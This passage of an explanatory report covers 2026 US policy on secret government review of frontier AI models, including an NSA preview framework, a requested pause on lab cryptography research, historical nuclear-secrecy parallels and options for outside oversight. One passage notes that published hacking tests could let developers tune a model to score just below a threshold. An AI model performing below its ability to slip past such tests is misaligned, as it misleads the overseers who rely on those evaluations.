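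Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*.

The administration said it wanted to protect American computer systems and inventions without burdening companies with regulation. The preview could help with the first aim, because if a model is good at finding software flaws, a company that runs power plants would want to use it before hackers can. The order does not explain why the tests have to be secret, but a published hacking test would presumably let developers tune a model to score just below the threshold and show attackers which abilities worried the government most. The European Union, by contrast, publishes the criteria it uses to sort AI systems by risk, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates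 Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out.

The government had still not published the framework in October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare. He called it a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had warned in June that companies could come to feel obliged to accept voluntary reviews. The export ban made that more likely, because any developer thinking of refusing a preview had just seen a competitor lose its newest products.

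Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. The order also has no criteria for trusted partners, so a company the government rejects cannot show that it qualified. The lack of criteria also matters commercially, because early access to the best model could be worth a great deal.

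The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system may miss dangerous models because developers can stay out of it. It also warns that collecting participants' details in government computers makes those computers a target for spies.

The government may already be going further than the order allows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime. The article did not name the models or explain what legal power officials had used, so the claim is hard to assess. In August, lawmakers had already attacked the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

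### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei added that Google had made similar but lesser progress, that it was unclear whether every company had paused, and that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On December 8 the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

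The two companies had issued a joint statement on December 5, which Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both planned to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

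The statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and it did not mention a pause. But the companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. In practice, they had created a compartment without a classification order, a contract or a new law. Voluntary secrecy avoids most of the First Amendment problem because nobody is forcing the companies to keep quiet.

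Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication helped other researchers and endangered nobody. The later findings concern cryptography now in use, which is a good reason to delay publication until people have replaced it.

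### Does secrecy make AI safer?

The case for secrecy is strongest when defenders need time. A bank can replace its encryption before criminals learn how to break it, but only if the method of attack stays secret long enough.

Secrecy can also send a rival in the wrong direction. Around the start of World War II, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold results that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. Mark and Scher, citing a history of classification, describe one unpublished measurement that showed graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. The secrecy worked partly because the Germans made a mistake, and a rival AI lab might not make one. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's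 campaign, found its success limited or ambiguous at best.

Hatz also describes Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak even from an AI project with security as tight as Los Alamos's. Rivals would stay close behind, so a lab that put off safety research until just before it built a powerful system would have little time to do it. Secrecy might still give the lab extra months, but a safety plan should not depend on them.

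The main safety argument against secrecy is that it shuts out people who could find mistakes. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why outside experts matter even when computers can check proofs. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. For the subtler AES result, a computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but an expert may still have to judge whether the theorem means what the researchers think it means.

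To estimate how much a few extra reviewers could help, suppose each person who examines a model has a 20 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw and a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking its secrets, all independently.

| Reviewers | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 2% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10% |

Increasing the number of reviewers from five to 20 greatly improves the chance of finding the flaw and adds little risk, while going from 20 to 100 mostly adds risk. Real reviewers aren't independent, because people who built a model together tend to share assumptions, so adding a few outsiders may help more than adding many employees.

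Secrecy can also lead to bad decisions about what to do with a technology. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put atomic energy under international control. According to Hatz's summary, they argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside an organization and undermine the trust that rivals need to cooperate. Officials are more likely to make bad choices if they can't discuss the facts with colleagues, and a government has little reason to accept a rival's promise of restraint if it can't see what the rival is doing. Zaidi and Dafoe count excessive secrecy among several reasons for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Cold War tensions and disputes over sovereignty also contributed, so openness alone might not have saved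 the plan.

A sealed project would also concentrate power. If a few officials or executives controlled a system far more capable than anything the public could use, they could use it against political opponents or competitors, and the people harmed might not know that the system existed. A government could keep the model's weights secret and still publish what the model can do, who may use it and for what purposes.

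### Who could check the work?

Liu proposes that the Department of Defense use cleared assessors from federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. The assessors could catch technical errors, but they work for the department that includes the NSA, so they might be slower to object when it wants to keep something secret. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would let outsiders check at least that part of the system.

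Congress could check the government's side of the arrangement. The law that requires reports on SAPs does not cover a voluntary agreement between an AI company and the NSA, although the intelligence committees oversee the agency in other ways. A new law could require the NSA to tell selected members each year which models it had reviewed, which releases it had tried to delay and which partners it had approved. Members would need technical staff to understand the reports, and they could not tell the public what they learned. People with access can also ignore a warning, as happened with the Navy's A-12. An annual public count of reviews and delays would reveal little about any model, and outsiders could compare it with official denials.

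The companies have begun to admit outsiders on their own initiative. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

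These evaluators can tell the public more than a cleared inspector or a briefed member of Congress could. But their access depends on agreements with the companies they examine, and redactions can hide details readers need to judge a conclusion. If the government classified the work, the evaluators would need clearances and official approval before publishing anything about it. A law that allowed classification could require an unclassified version of each report and let evaluators appeal to someone outside the agency when officials removed too much.
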